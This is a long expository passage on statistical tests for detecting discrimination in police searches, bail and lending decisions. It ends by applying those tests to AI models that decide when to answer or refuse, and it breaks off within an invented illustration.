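The model is Bayesian, so it also needs priors, which describe how plausible each value is before the data come in. The priors for the race terms are deliberately vague, so that almost any average risk between 2% and 98% is plausible. For department terms and thresholds, the model estimates a typical value and a spread from all the departments together. If a department has stopped very few Asian drivers, this moves its estimates for them towards the state average. Simoiu and colleagues tried broader priors and got the same main results.

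### Thresholds in North Carolina

Simoiu and colleagues obtained records of 9.5 million stops made in North Carolina from 2009 to 2014. They left out the state patrol, whose officers made 47% of the stops but only 12% of the searches, and kept the 100 largest local departments, which made 4.5 million stops. The thresholds below are averages across those departments, with 95% intervals in brackets.

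| Drivers | Stops | Search rate | Success rate | Estimated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 2,227,214 | 3.1% | 32% | 15% (14–16%) |
| Black | 1,810,608 | 5.4% | 29% | 7% (3–10%) |
| Hispanic | 384,186 | 4.1% | 19% | 6% (5–8%) |
| Asian | 67,508 | 1.7% | 26% | 13% (11–16%) |

On these estimates, officers searched Black and Hispanic drivers on about half as much suspicion as white drivers. The simpler tests also suggest bias against both groups statewide, since officers searched them more often than white drivers and with less success. The results for Asian drivers are mixed. The outcome test suggests bias against them because searches of them succeeded less often than searches of white drivers, but officers also searched them less often, and the estimated threshold for searching them is close to the one for white drivers.

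The simpler tests give much less clear results for individual departments. They agreed on bias against Black drivers in 57 of the 100 departments and on bias against white drivers in one, but contradicted each other in the other 42. The threshold test found lower thresholds for Black and Hispanic drivers in nearly every department.

In Raleigh, for instance, officers searched 4% of Black drivers and 2% of white drivers, and found contraband in 16% of searches of Black drivers and 13% of searches of white drivers. The outcome test therefore suggests that officers were biased against white drivers. The threshold test estimates a search threshold of 6% for Black drivers and 9% for white drivers, and attributes the success rates to a larger number of high-risk Black drivers. Simoiu and colleagues admit it's hard to know which test is right. They favour the threshold test partly because stops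 of Black drivers were three times as likely to lead to a search for contraband in plain view, which could explain the larger number of high-risk drivers. They also point out that bias against white drivers would contradict earlier research.

### Checks on the model

Simoiu and colleagues checked whether the fitted model could reproduce the data. Its search rates were typically within 0.1 percentage points of the real ones, and its success rates were within about 3 points. They also created artificial data in which officers' thresholds varied from stop to stop with a standard deviation of up to 5 points, and the gap between the groups remained.

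Thresholds that vary for a legitimate reason are a bigger worry. If officers search more readily at night and stop more Black drivers at night, the test could show a racial gap that is due to the night-time policy. The gaps remained when Simoiu and colleagues ran the test separately by year, time of day, age and gender. They also remained when the researchers counted only searches that required "probable cause", a higher legal standard, and tried to exclude people on probation. This last check changed the thresholds a lot, to 40% for white drivers, 38% for Asian drivers, 21% for Hispanic drivers and 8% for Black drivers. The records did not include the suspected offence, so the researchers couldn't rule out that officers had suspected Black and Hispanic drivers of more serious crimes and searched them more readily for that reason.

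Finally, they replaced race with the day of the week, and then with the season, and the test correctly showed little difference. This is some evidence that the test avoids false alarms, though only in an easy case, since drivers stopped on different days probably have much the same risk distribution. Any of these tests would have more difficulty with groups whose distributions have different shapes.

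### A faster version

The original test took hours to run on large datasets, mostly because beta distributions are slow to work with. *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination* replaced them with what it calls discriminant distributions. People with weapons and people without them each give off a signal, and the signals of each kind follow a bell curve. Two numbers describe a group: φ, the share of people with weapons, and δ, the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. The probability that someone with signal x has a weapon is

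g(x) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − φ)/φ) × exp(−δx + δ²/2)).

The two bell curves must have the same width. Otherwise a stronger signal would sometimes mean a lower risk, and a cut-off on the signal would not correspond to a threshold on risk.

The paper used 2.7 million pedestrian stops in New York City from 2008 to 2012 to study decisions to frisk people, or pat them down for weapons. The new version took less than a minute to run, compared with nearly two hours for the old one, and again found lower thresholds for Black and Hispanic people. Its estimates correlated at 0.95 with those of the original model. The paper treats this agreement as a robustness check because the two models use different distributions. But it also shows that discriminant distributions can approximate beta distributions fairly well, so the agreement is little evidence of how the estimates would change under a distribution with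 a very different shape.

Decisions to stop someone are harder to study, because the police don't record the people they don't stop. The paper used census figures to estimate the racial mix of the people officers might have stopped. From about 723,000 stops for suspected weapons, it estimated thresholds of roughly 6% for white people, 2% for Hispanic people and 1% for Black people. These estimates hardly changed when it halved or doubled the assumed share of white people on the street.

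The extra speed also made national studies easier. An earlier analysis of US traffic stops needed a separate model for each state, but the new version could fit one model to 22 million stops in 30 minutes.

### What the estimates rest on

Gaebler and Goel object that the threshold test, which Goel helped invent, is sensitive to the exact form of the model, and that the data alone do not identify its estimates.

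The threshold estimates for North Carolina depend heavily on the model's assumptions. If officers judge risk accurately, everyone they search has a risk at or above the threshold, so the success rate can't be lower than the threshold. The threshold is therefore at most 32% for white drivers and 29% for Black drivers. Without further assumptions, the rates can't narrow these ranges. Suppose 3.1% of white drivers had a 32% chance of carrying contraband and the rest had almost none. Officers would have searched the same drivers with a threshold of 2% or 31%. The estimate of 15% comes from combining the rates with the beta distributions, the race and department terms, and the priors.

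A good fit to the data doesn't show that a model has recovered the right standard either. Simoiu and colleagues' two situations with red and blue drivers have identical search and success rates but opposite double standards, so a model of either one would fit the data perfectly. Assuming that racial differences in the odds are the same in every department helps to choose between such possibilities, but the assumption may be wrong. For example, if one department stops Black drivers on flimsy pretexts while another stops everyone for speeding, the racial differences among stopped drivers would vary between the two departments.

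In *The Cross-Context Threshold Test*, Yuan and Ye (2026) found signs of this problem in the New York data. They looked at stops made at times of the evening that are light for part of the year and dark for the rest. Officers' thresholds might change in the dark, when race is harder to see, but Yuan and Ye assume that each group's risks should not. When they ran the threshold test separately on daylight and darkness stops, it estimated very different risk distributions for the same racial groups. These differences may be changes in thresholds that the test misestimated as changes in risk. They may also reflect real differences in risk, since the daylight stops come disproportionately from summer.

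Their alternative uses the same risk distribution for daylight and darkness, and does not allow a group's threshold to be higher in darkness than in daylight. In simulations, it detected more of the biased precincts than the standard test did, but estimated the thresholds less accurately. Yuan and Ye attribute the standard test's better estimates to overfitting. The new test had an advantage because the simulated data satisfied its assumptions.

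The rule about darkness also has a flaw. Yuan and Ye argue that it makes the thresholds of different races more alike at night, but it would allow thresholds of 30% and 31% in daylight to fall to 29% and 10% in darkness. They acknowledge that any threshold test has to assume a shape for the risk distribution, and that the shape may be wrong.

### The robust outcome test

Gaebler and Goel assume less by trying to establish only which group faces the higher threshold, without estimating the thresholds themselves. Their robust outcome test combines the two oldest tests. In lending, it indicates discrimination against a group if lenders approve that group less often *and* its approved borrowers repay more often. If only one of these is true, the result is inconclusive.

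The test needs one main assumption, about how the mix of groups changes with risk. Take 100 applicants from each of two groups:

| Chance of repaying | 30% | 55% | 65% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10 | 20 | 20 | 50 |
| Group B | 50 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Group B's share of applicants at this level | 83% | 50% | 50% | 17% |

Group B's share never rises as the chance of repaying goes up. The assumption is that the share either never rises, as here, or never falls. It would fail if group B made up most of the applicants with a 30% chance of repaying and most of those with a 90% chance, but few of those in between. Statisticians call this condition the monotone likelihood ratio property, because it is equivalent to the ratio of the two groups' risk distributions moving in one direction. Gaebler and Goel expect it to hold when good and bad risks are about equally hard for lenders to tell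 apart in both groups.

In the formal version, G is 1 for members of one group and 0 for members of the other, R is the estimated probability of success, D = 1 means that the decision-maker acts, and Y = 1 means that the action succeeds. The theorem assumes that Pr(G = 1 | R = r) moves in one direction as r rises, and that both groups have members at every level of risk. If

0 < Pr(D = 1 | G = 1) < Pr(D = 1 | G = 0)

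and

Pr(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = 1) > Pr(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = 0),

then t₀ < t₁. In words, a group with a lower decision rate and a higher success rate must face the higher threshold.

The proof in Gaebler and Goel's supplement is short. When the condition holds, one group is safer throughout. Compared with the other group, at least as many of its members are above any given threshold, and those members repay at least as often on average. Suppose the bank does not hold group B to a higher threshold than group A. There are two possibilities:

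- If group B is the safer group, the bank would approve at least as many of its applicants under equal thresholds, and a lower threshold for group B would only add to them. Group B can't have the lower approval rate.
- If group A is the safer group, its approved borrowers would repay at least as often under equal thresholds, and a lower threshold for group B would only let in riskier borrowers from that group. Group B can't have the higher repayment rate.

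Either way, the benchmark test and the outcome test can't both wrongly indicate discrimination against group B. The auditor doesn't need to know which group is safer, or anything about individual applicants, so missing credit histories don't matter. Gaebler and Goel also prove a more general version of this result for decision-makers who become more likely to act gradually, rather than at a sharp cut-off, as risk changes, and for outcomes such as the amount repaid.

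Because a loan is a benefit and a search is a burden, the signs flip between them:

| Decision | Decision rate for the group | Success rate for the group | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan | Lower | Higher | Higher | Discrimination against the group |
| Search | Higher | Lower | Lower | Discrimination against the group |

An auditor who used the lending rule on police searches would get the direction of the bias exactly backwards.

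### Does the condition hold in practice?

Gaebler and Goel checked the condition by building statistical models of individual risk for applicants to an online lender, defendants with COMPAS scores in Broward County, pedestrians stopped by the New York police, and law students who later took the bar exam. In each of these four settings, they compared white people with Black people and with Hispanic people. In every comparison, the mix of groups moved in roughly one direction as risk rose, though never perfectly.

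Gaebler and Goel acknowledge that the theorem concerns risk as judged from everything the decision-maker knew, while the models in these checks used only recorded information. An officer may have seen a nervous glance that nobody wrote down. The lending and police models also could be trained only on people who received loans or were frisked, because the outcomes for everyone else are unknown. The checks make the condition more plausible, but can't show that it holds for the officers' own judgements.

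They then ran simulations to see how much small violations of the condition matter. Using the estimated risk distributions, they tried a wide range of thresholds for each group, calculated the resulting decision and success rates, and applied both tests to those rates. When the robust test reached a conclusion, it almost always got the direction right, and when the thresholds were equal it was nearly always inconclusive. The standard outcome test often indicated discrimination where there was none, or against the group that was treated better. These results are encouraging, but they provide little evidence about larger violations because all the simulated groups came from settings where the condition nearly held.

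### California and the inconclusive cases

In their main application, Gaebler and Goel ran the robust test on the California police stops. It indicated discrimination against Black people in 33 of the 56 agencies and against Hispanic people in 32. Nearly all the other results were inconclusive, including most of those where the standard outcome test had seemed to show bias against white people.

This looks more sensible than the standard test's results. But Gaebler and Goel could not check the condition in California, because officers recorded many details only when they searched. They rely instead on how well the condition held for pedestrians in New York.

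The same rule, applied to the North Carolina figures, would indicate discrimination against Black drivers in 57 departments and against white drivers in one, and would be inconclusive in 42. Raleigh is one of the 42, because officers there searched Black drivers more often than white drivers and also found contraband on them more often. The threshold test gives an answer for Raleigh only because it relies on more assumptions.

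An inconclusive result doesn't mean that the decision-maker is fair. Suppose a bank approves everyone in group A, from the table of 200 applicants, who has at least a 50% chance of repaying. It approves 90 of the 100, and about 77% of them should repay. The results for group B depend on its threshold:

| Threshold for group B | Approval rate | Repayment rate | Robust outcome test |
|---|---|---|---|
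| 50% | 50% | 66% | Inconclusive |
| 60% | 30% | 73% | Inconclusive |
| 70% | 10% | 90% | Discrimination against group B |

With a threshold of 60%, the bank rejects people in group B who have a 55% chance of repaying and approves people in group A with the same chance. That is a double standard, but group A is so much safer that its borrowers still repay more often than group B's. The standard outcome test would suggest that the bank discriminated against group A. The robust test detects the bias against group B only when it becomes severe. Gaebler and Goel found the same pattern in their simulations, where the robust test was inconclusive most often in the law student setting, which had the largest differences in average risk. When the robust test does detect a double standard, it does not measure how large it is.

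### When the condition fails

The robust test can be wrong when one group is much easier to judge than the other. In an example from Gaebler and Goel's supplement, a bank applies a 50% threshold to a red group and a blue group, and the blue group's risks are more spread out. The bank approves 50% of red applicants, of whom 62% repay, and 38% of blue applicants, of whom 67% repay. Because blue applicants have a lower approval rate and a higher repayment rate, the test indicates discrimination against them, even though the bank used the same threshold for both groups.

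For two beta distributions, the condition holds only if one group has an α at least as high as the other's and a β no higher. The red and blue drivers in situation A meet this requirement, and the robust test correctly finds discrimination against red drivers. In situation B, the blue group's α and β are both much lower than the red group's, so the condition fails. The search and success rates are the same as in situation A, so the test gives the same answer, which is now wrong. Simoiu and colleagues consider situation B realistic, which is a reason to doubt the condition in any study of searches.

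Gaebler and Goel suggest that a failure of the condition may itself be suspicious, because a lender might be ignoring useful information to hide an intention to discriminate. For example, a bank that judges minority applicants only by their neighbourhood would see them all as similar risks. But an auditor can't tell from decision and success rates whether the condition has failed. The auditor would need detailed records on individuals, and with good enough records could estimate their risks directly and use a different method. The robust test is therefore most useful when data are scarce, but its main assumption is also hardest to check then.

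## What do borderline cases reveal, and what do they leave open?

The robust test can give the wrong answer when one group's risks are much more spread out than the other's. An auditor could avoid this by looking only at borderline cases. In Simoiu and colleagues' example of red and blue drivers, borderline drivers are those whom officers only just decide to search, so their chance of carrying contraband equals the search threshold. In situation A, searches of borderline drivers would find contraband 30% of the time for red drivers and 35% for blue. In situation B, the figures would be 30% and 25%. Drivers far above the threshold don't affect this comparison, so it gives the right answer in both situations.

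Economists call this a marginal outcome test. It is closer to Becker's original argument about marginal applicants, but it is hard to apply because court and police records don't show which cases were borderline.

### Judges of differing leniency

Some courts assign cases to judges roughly at random, and some judges are more lenient than others. Suppose two bail judges each receive 1,000 similar defendants. The stricter judge releases 600, and 90 of them commit a new offence before trial. The more lenient judge releases 700, and 120 of them do. If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict judge would have released, 30 of the 100 extra defendants commit a new offence. That is a rate of 30%, compared with 17% for all the defendants the lenient judge releases.

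Those 100 people are the borderline cases, because one judge would release them and the other would detain them. The closer two judges are in leniency, the closer these defendants are to the margin. An auditor can repeat the calculation for each race. If the rate is 30% for borderline white defendants and 10% for borderline Black defendants, judges seem to require Black defendants to be safer than white defendants before releasing them.

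Economists call the judge's leniency an instrumental variable because it changes who goes free without changing how risky the defendants are. The method assumes that judges affect offending only by releasing or detaining people. It also assumes monotonicity, meaning that a lenient judge releases everyone a stricter judge would. If the lenient judge instead detained 50 people the strict judge would have released, and released 150 the strict judge would have detained, the 30 extra offences would reflect both groups. Dividing by 100 would not give the risk of either.

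### Bail decisions in Miami and Philadelphia

In *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Yang (2018) applied this method to 256,253 cases from Philadelphia and Miami-Dade. Bail suits the test because judges have the narrow legal task of releasing most defendants while limiting the risk that they offend or miss a court date. Seven full-time judges heard the Philadelphia cases in rotating shifts, and 170 judges took turns at weekend hearings in Miami. After adjustment for court and time, yearly release rates differed by 54 percentage points between the strictest and the most lenient judges.

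The table below shows estimated rates of rearrest before the end of the case. The first row, from the *Online Appendix* to Arnold, Dobbie and Yang (2020), covers all released defendants and adjusts for recorded characteristics.

| | White defendants | Black defendants | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average released defendant | 18.1% | 18.8% | −0.7 points |
| Borderline defendant | 23.6% | 1.4% | 22.2 points |

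The standard outcome test would suggest a slight bias against white defendants, but the marginal test suggests a large bias against Black defendants. A second method, which weights every judge equally, gave a difference of 23.1 points.

These estimates are imprecise. The 22.2-point estimate has a standard error of about 10 points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 2 to 42. The evidence comes mostly from Miami, where the difference was 26 points. In Philadelphia it was 4.5 points, with a standard error of 18, so the Philadelphia data alone could not show bias in either direction.

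We also shouldn't treat the 1.4% figure as a standard that any judge deliberately applied. If judges released the safest defendants first, the borderline ones should be the riskiest of those they released. Borderline white defendants were riskier than the average released white defendant, but borderline Black defendants were far safer than the average released Black defendant. Arnold, Dobbie and Yang infer that judges made substantial errors in predicting which Black defendants would be rearrested, releasing some risky people and disagreeing about safer ones.

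Policing could also distort the comparison. If police are more likely to rearrest a Black person who has offended, the records overstate the offending of borderline Black defendants, and the true difference is larger than the estimate.

### Vehicle searches in Texas

Feigenberg and Miller (2021), in *Would Eliminating Racial Disparities in Motor Vehicle Searches Have Efficiency Costs?*, used differences between state troopers in a similar way. They studied about five million speeding stops that the Texas Highway Patrol made from 2009 to 2015, choosing speeding because troopers have less discretion over whom to stop for it than for minor offences. Troopers were not randomly assigned to drivers, so Feigenberg and Miller compared troopers who worked in the same patrol area at similar times of the week.

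Some troopers almost never searched anyone, while others searched more than 3% of the drivers they stopped. For each racial group, Feigenberg and Miller plotted the share of stops that turned up contraband against the share that led to a search. The slope of each group's line is the success rate of the extra searches that more active troopers make.

| Drivers | Search rate | Success rate, all searches | Success rate, extra searches |
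|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.8% | 37% | 38% |
| Black | 2.2% | 33% | 35% |
| Hispanic | 1.2% | 25% | 30% |

The lines were nearly straight, so troopers who searched twice as often found contraband about twice as often. Average and borderline searches were about equally successful, so infra-marginality was not a problem. The difference between white and Black drivers in the last column could easily be due to chance, and it disappeared under a second estimation method. The lower rate for Hispanic drivers was statistically significant. A marginal outcome test would therefore indicate bias against Hispanic drivers but not against Black drivers, whom troopers searched nearly three times as often as white drivers.

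This can happen because troopers are bad at telling which suspicious drivers have contraband. Suppose 10% of drivers in each group look suspicious, and a third of those have contraband. Troopers search 10% of the suspicious white drivers and 30% of the suspicious Black drivers, chosen roughly at random. In each group, a third of the searches find contraband, and a third of any extra searches would too. The test detects nothing, even though a suspicious Black driver is three times as likely to be searched as an equally suspicious white driver.

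Feigenberg and Miller could not check directly for this kind of bias because they could not count the suspicious drivers whom troopers let go. But they estimate that troopers could search every group at the same rate and find more contraband with the same total number of searches. The unequal search rates therefore had no apparent benefit for law enforcement.

That estimate depends on what would happen if individual troopers changed how often they search. A straight line fitted across troopers could mislead if those who search most are also the most skilled. However, troopers with high and low search rates searched similar kinds of drivers, and when the same trooper's search rate varied between places, the extra searches were about as successful as the comparison between troopers predicted.

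### What does a failed test prove?

Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy (2020), in *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making*, argue that an auditor who knows the outcomes of borderline cases exactly may still be unable to tell whether the decision-maker is biased. Their objection applies to judges who care about more than the measured outcome.

A hypothetical judge accepts more risk from defendants with children because detention would disrupt their families. The judge uses the same cut-offs for every race, and Black and white defendants have the same number of children on average. The risks below are invented.

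| Number of children | Highest risk the judge accepts | Risk, white defendants | Risk, Black defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 50% | 40% |
| One | 30% | 45% | 30% |
| Two | 40% | 40% | 20% |

The borderline white defendants have two children and a 40% risk, while the borderline Black defendants have one child and a 30% risk. The marginal outcome test compares these risks and indicates bias against Black defendants, although race has no effect on the judge's cut-offs.

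The test can also miss real bias. Suppose the judge lowers every cut-off by 10 points for Black defendants. If the borderline white defendants have one child and the borderline Black defendants have two, both groups have a 30% risk, so the test shows no difference.

Canay and colleagues express the judge's rule as

release if E[Δ | r, v] ≤ τ(z, r, v),

where Δ is the effect of release on misconduct, r is the defendant's race, v stands for the defendant's other characteristics, and z identifies the judge. The cut-off τ includes everything else that matters to the judge, as well as any errors in predicting misconduct. Economists call this a generalized Roy model. The paper proves that if τ can vary with v, the difference between borderline white and Black defendants can be positive, negative or zero, whether or not the judge is biased. The problem can arise even when v is unrelated to race,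 as with the number of children in the example.

The test works if the cut-off depends only on the judge and the defendant's race, as in an extended Roy model. The difference in borderline outcomes then equals the difference in cut-offs, τ(z, w) − τ(z, b). In bail cases, judges would have to ignore job losses and family disruption, for example, and their prediction errors could not vary with defendants' other characteristics. These are strong assumptions, which Canay and colleagues consider more reasonable for loan officers, who have a well-measured goal and strong incentives to pursue it.

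Their argument exposed a mistake in the bail study's formal definition of bias, which compared a judge's treatment of otherwise identical Black and white defendants. In their 2020 correction, Arnold, Dobbie and Yang replaced it with a comparison of borderline defendants, which they said was what they had meant. The test is valid by construction under the new definition, but the judge who favours parents now counts as biased.

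The original study did check for other influences on judges. When Arnold, Dobbie and Yang reweighted the data so that Black and white defendants had similar recorded characteristics, the difference was about 24 points, close to the main estimate. They also looked separately at violent crime, which judges might care about most, and found a difference of 8 points, too imprecise to be conclusive. These checks are useful, but they can't account for things the court files leave out, such as a defendant's demeanour.

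### Hull's reply

Hull (2021), in *What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making*, argues that the test remains informative if researchers define bias differently. The only assumption is that the judge can rank defendants from most to least suitable for release, with some borderline cases of each race. Let U be a defendant's place in this ranking, so that the judge releases anyone with U ≤ 0. Let Y* be 1 if the defendant would commit misconduct after release and 0 otherwise, let R be the defendant's race, and let S be any other information the judge might use. Hull then defines three kinds of behaviour:

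- A judge engages in *accurate statistical discrimination* if some S exists for which U = E[Y* | R, S] − t. The judge predicts misconduct accurately, perhaps using race, and applies one threshold t to everyone.
- A judge engages in *canonical taste-based discrimination* if some S exists for which U = E[Y* | R, S] − t(R), with different thresholds for white and Black defendants.
- A judge's decisions exhibit *racial bias* if no S makes the equation for accurate statistical discrimination true.

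The test measures the difference in misconduct between borderline white and Black defendants:

β = E[Y* | U = 0, R = w] − E[Y* | U = 0, R = b].

Under Proposition 1, if a judge engages in canonical taste-based discrimination, then β ≠ 0. Under Proposition 2, if β ≠ 0, the judge's decisions exhibit racial bias.

Both propositions follow from the fact that accurate predictions are right on average. A borderline defendant has U = 0, so the judge's prediction equals the threshold. If the predictions are accurate, the misconduct rate among borderline defendants of each race must also equal the threshold for that race, so β = t(w) − t(b). β is therefore non-zero when the thresholds differ, which proves Proposition 1. It is zero when the judge predicts accurately and uses a single threshold, so a non-zero β means the judge either predicts inaccurately or uses different thresholds, which proves Proposition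 2.

A judge who predicts inaccurately might still pass the test, since misjudging defendants of both races can leave the borderline cases equally risky. A failed test doesn't show whether the cause was prejudice or false beliefs, since both can lead to the same decisions.

Hull also objects that the definition favoured by Canay and colleagues depends on which information the researcher includes in v. A judge might overlook part of each defendant's file, predict accurately from the rest, and apply one threshold. A researcher who includes the whole file in v will find that the judge's threshold seems to vary with the overlooked details, and must conclude that the test is uninformative. The judge passes under Hull's definition, which seems right, because the judge is inattentive but treats the races alike.

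The two papers share most of their mathematics and differ mainly in what they call bias. For the judge who favours parents, β is 10 points. Under Hull's framework, this correctly rules out the possibility that the judge only predicts misconduct and applies one threshold. But it also means the decisions count as racially biased, which most readers would take to mean something worse than sympathy for parents. An auditor who finds a non-zero β would do better to report only that accurate, race-neutral prediction of the measured outcome can't explain the decisions.

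### Selective labels and New York City

Borderline cases reveal little about people far from the threshold, and researchers often don't know how those people would have behaved. A court learns whether a defendant offends before trial only if a judge releases that defendant, just as a bank learns only about the borrowers it approves. This problem, called selective labels, prevents an auditor from directly comparing how judges treat white and Black defendants who would behave the same way after release.

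In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021) found a way to make this comparison using only the average risk of each group, without knowing how each detained defendant would have behaved. Suppose a judge hears 1,000 cases from each group, and a researcher estimates that 25% of the white defendants and 30% of the Black defendants would commit misconduct if released.

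| | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Released | 780 | 710 |
| Released and committed misconduct | 150 | 150 |
| Release rate, would commit misconduct | 150 of 250 (60%) | 150 of 300 (50%) |
| Release rate, would not | 630 of 750 (84%) | 560 of 700 (80%) |

The overall release rates differ by 7 points. The difference is 10 points among defendants who would commit misconduct and 4 points among those who would not. Since 27.5% of the defendants would commit misconduct, the weighted average of these differences is 0.275 × 10 + 0.725 × 4, or about 5.7 points. The remaining 1.3 points reflect the difference in risk between the groups.

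Arnold, Dobbie and Hull estimate average risk by imagining a judge who releases nearly everyone. When defendants are randomly assigned to judges, the misconduct rate among those this judge releases would be close to the average risk of the whole group. No such judge exists, so they extrapolate from the most lenient real ones. For example, if judges who release 70%, 80% and 90% of Black defendants see misconduct rates of 21%, 24% and 27% among those they release, a straight line through these rates gives an estimated average risk of 30% at full release.

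This method assumes that judges see similar defendants and that the line continues in the same way beyond the data, but it does not assume monotonicity or any theory of how judges decide. The line could bend upwards, because the people whom even lenient judges detain may be unusually dangerous. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull tried several forms of extrapolation and reached similar conclusions.

In New York City, judges released white defendants 6.8 percentage points more often than Black defendants. By the paper's most conservative estimates, 4.2 of those points, or 62%, came from unequal treatment of people with the same potential for misconduct, which the paper classes as discrimination. It found that 87% of judges discriminated against Black defendants in this way. Controlling for recorded characteristics such as criminal history and type of crime reduced the 4.2 points by 0.7. An ordinary benchmark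 test that controlled for these characteristics would therefore have missed the part of the unequal treatment that came through them.

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull's 62% comes from a deliberately broad measure of discrimination, based on the legal idea of disparate impact. It tests whether people who would behave alike have the same chance of release, not whether the judge holds them to the same standard. Grossman and colleagues rejected this measure because it can indicate discrimination by a judge who applies one threshold to everyone. For the same reason, the 62% is not the share of the gap that came from a double standard.

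### Discrimination based on accurate group statistics

Ayres's point that outcome tests can miss officers who use race to estimate risk also applies to judges, even when an auditor looks only at borderline cases. Suppose a judge releases anyone whose risk is below 30%, and Black defendants in this court are riskier on average. A white defendant and a Black defendant have identical files, but the judge uses race to estimate their risk at 28% and 32%, respectively. The judge therefore releases the white defendant and detains the Black defendant because of race. But if the estimates are accurate, borderline defendants of both races have a 30% risk, so β is zero.

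US law may forbid this use of race, so a judge who passes the test could still be breaking the law. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull added a model of judges' preferences and skill, and found evidence of both racial bias and statistical discrimination in New York. In the model, the higher average risk of Black defendants made the discrimination worse, but judges also had less precise information about those defendants' risk, which partly offset this effect. A marginal outcome test would have missed the statistical discrimination.

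The two measures still conflict when used together. Hull points out that when groups differ in risk, treating equally qualified people alike on average generally requires some difference between the groups at the margin. A judge who scored zero on the New York measure would therefore usually fail the marginal outcome test.

### When people adapt to the rule

The analysis so far assumes that the defendants' risks are fixed. Lee, Pai and Vohra (2021) show in *Outcome Tests for Policies* that when people change their behaviour in response to a rule, a decision-maker with no preference between groups may choose a rule that fails the marginal outcome test.

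Suppose a police chief sets search policy for two groups of drivers, and a search is worthwhile only if its expected benefit is at least a fifth of the value of finding contraband. In the first group, searches don't deter anyone from carrying contraband, so the chief should search drivers who have at least a 20% chance of carrying it. In the second group, some drivers hear about the searches and stop carrying contraband. If the deterrent effect of each search is worth a tenth of a find, the chief should search drivers in this group who have at least a 10% chance of carrying contraband. Borderline searches then succeed 20% of the time in the first group and 10% in the second. An auditor would suspect bias, even though the chief places the same value on a find, and the same value on deterrence, in both groups.

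In the formal model, π_g(s) is the share of group g who behave as the decision-maker wants when the threshold is s. If this share doesn't vary with the threshold, the best rule gives both groups the same ratio of good to bad behaviour among borderline cases, which is what the usual marginal outcome test checks for. If the share does vary, the best rule also depends on its rate of change, π′_g(s), and the borderline ratios will generally differ between groups. Lee and colleagues derive a corrected test that includes this rate. To use it, an auditor would need a model of people's motives, or data from decision-makers with slightly different thresholds.

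Knowles, Persico and Todd also assumed that drivers adapt, but in their model this made the outcome test valid. The results differ because their officers take drivers' behaviour as given when deciding whom to search, while the chief sets a policy in advance and accounts for its deterrent effect. Lee and colleagues think the same can apply to an institution that chooses an algorithm for approving loans or screening job applications.

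The rule is fair only in that the chief has no preference between the groups. Innocent drivers in the group that responds to searches still face more of them and might reasonably object. It is also unclear how often deterrence is strong enough to matter. When Texas sent many more troopers to the Mexican border in 2014, Feigenberg and Miller found that stops and searches rose sharply but success rates hardly changed. That suggests the extra searches deterred few drivers.

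### Testing one officer at a time

The judge and trooper studies examine borderline cases by comparing decision-makers. In *Testing for Racial Bias in Police Traffic Searches*, Shea (2023) instead tests each officer separately, so the test does not assume that officers share the same standards or judge drivers equally well.

In Shea's model, an officer's threshold can also vary from stop to stop instead of being fixed for each race. An officer is biased if the thresholds follow a different pattern for white and minority drivers. For example, the officer might search 20% of white drivers who have a 10% chance of carrying contraband, and 40% of minority drivers with the same chance. The bias could reverse for drivers who are more likely to carry contraband.

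Shea learns about these patterns from variation in the time and setting of stops. An officer may meet riskier drivers at night, for example, without becoming any more willing to search a driver of a given risk. The officer's pattern of thresholds for each race then has to fit the search and success rates in every setting. Many patterns may fit, so Shea works out the full range consistent with the data. The officer fails the test if no single pattern could account for the searches of both groups.

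Shea applied the test to the 50 Nashville officers who made the most searches between 2010 and 2019. On average, they had stopped more than 2,100 drivers and searched more than 250 in each group. Six officers failed at the 5% significance level in at least one of two sets of estimates. A test at that level will flag, on average, two or three out of 50 unbiased officers by chance, or more when run twice, so some of the six may be false alarms. Some of the other 44 may also be biased, because passing means only that at least one shared pattern fits the data.

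For the officers who failed, Shea calculated upper and lower limits on how much their search rates would change if they treated minority drivers as they treated white drivers. An auditor might conclude, for instance, that an officer's search rate for minority drivers would fall by one to five percentage points. To give a single figure, the auditor would need stronger assumptions, such as a fixed threshold for each race or the same distribution of risk for every officer.

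The method still assumes that, within each race, an officer's thresholds don't depend on characteristics missing from the data. Shea gives the example of an officer who dislikes facial tattoos. If tattoos are more common in one group, the dislike could show up in the test as racial bias. Canay and colleagues require much the same restriction for the marginal outcome test, and reporting a range instead of a single figure does not remove the need for it.

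## Do these tests carry over when the decision-maker is a model?

A model that answers some questions and says "I don't know" to others is deciding when to act, much as a lender does. So is a model that helps with some requests and refuses others. Each element of the tests has a counterpart:

| Element | Lender | Model answering questions | Model screening requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Approve or reject | Answer or abstain | Help or refuse |
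| Outcome | The borrower repays | The answer is right | The help leads to harm |
| Risk | Probability of repayment | Probability that the answer is right | Probability of harm |
| Threshold | Lowest probability at which it approves | Lowest probability at which it answers | Probability of harm at which it starts to refuse |
| Group | Race of the applicant | Subject of the question | People the request is about |

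Risk is the hardest element to carry over, because it isn't obvious whether to use the model's estimated probability or the true one. Suppose a model is overconfident about history, so that when it estimates a 60% chance of being right, the true figure is 45%. Its estimates for law are accurate. If it answers whenever its own estimate is at least 60%, the true threshold is 45% for history and 60% for law. Gaebler and Goel discuss a similar case, in which a bank applies a uniform cut-off but its repayment estimates are too low for one group. They count this as a double standard, even if the bank didn't intend it, because they define thresholds in terms of true risk. A developer could reasonably write a rule about either kind of probability, but an auditor needs to know which one the rule refers to.

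### An illustration with a 60% rule

Suppose a developer promises that its model will "answer only if at least 60% likely to be right", where "likely" refers to the true probability. An auditor asks the model 100 history questions and 100 law questions. All figures below are invented.

| | Case 1, history | Case 1, law | Case 2, history | Case 2, law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the questions | 95% likely to be right | 65% | 75% | 95% |
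| Other half | 30% | 30% | 30% | 55% |
| Model's threshold | 60% | 60% | 60% | 50% |
| Share answered | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Accuracy when it answers | 95% | 65% | 75% | 75% |

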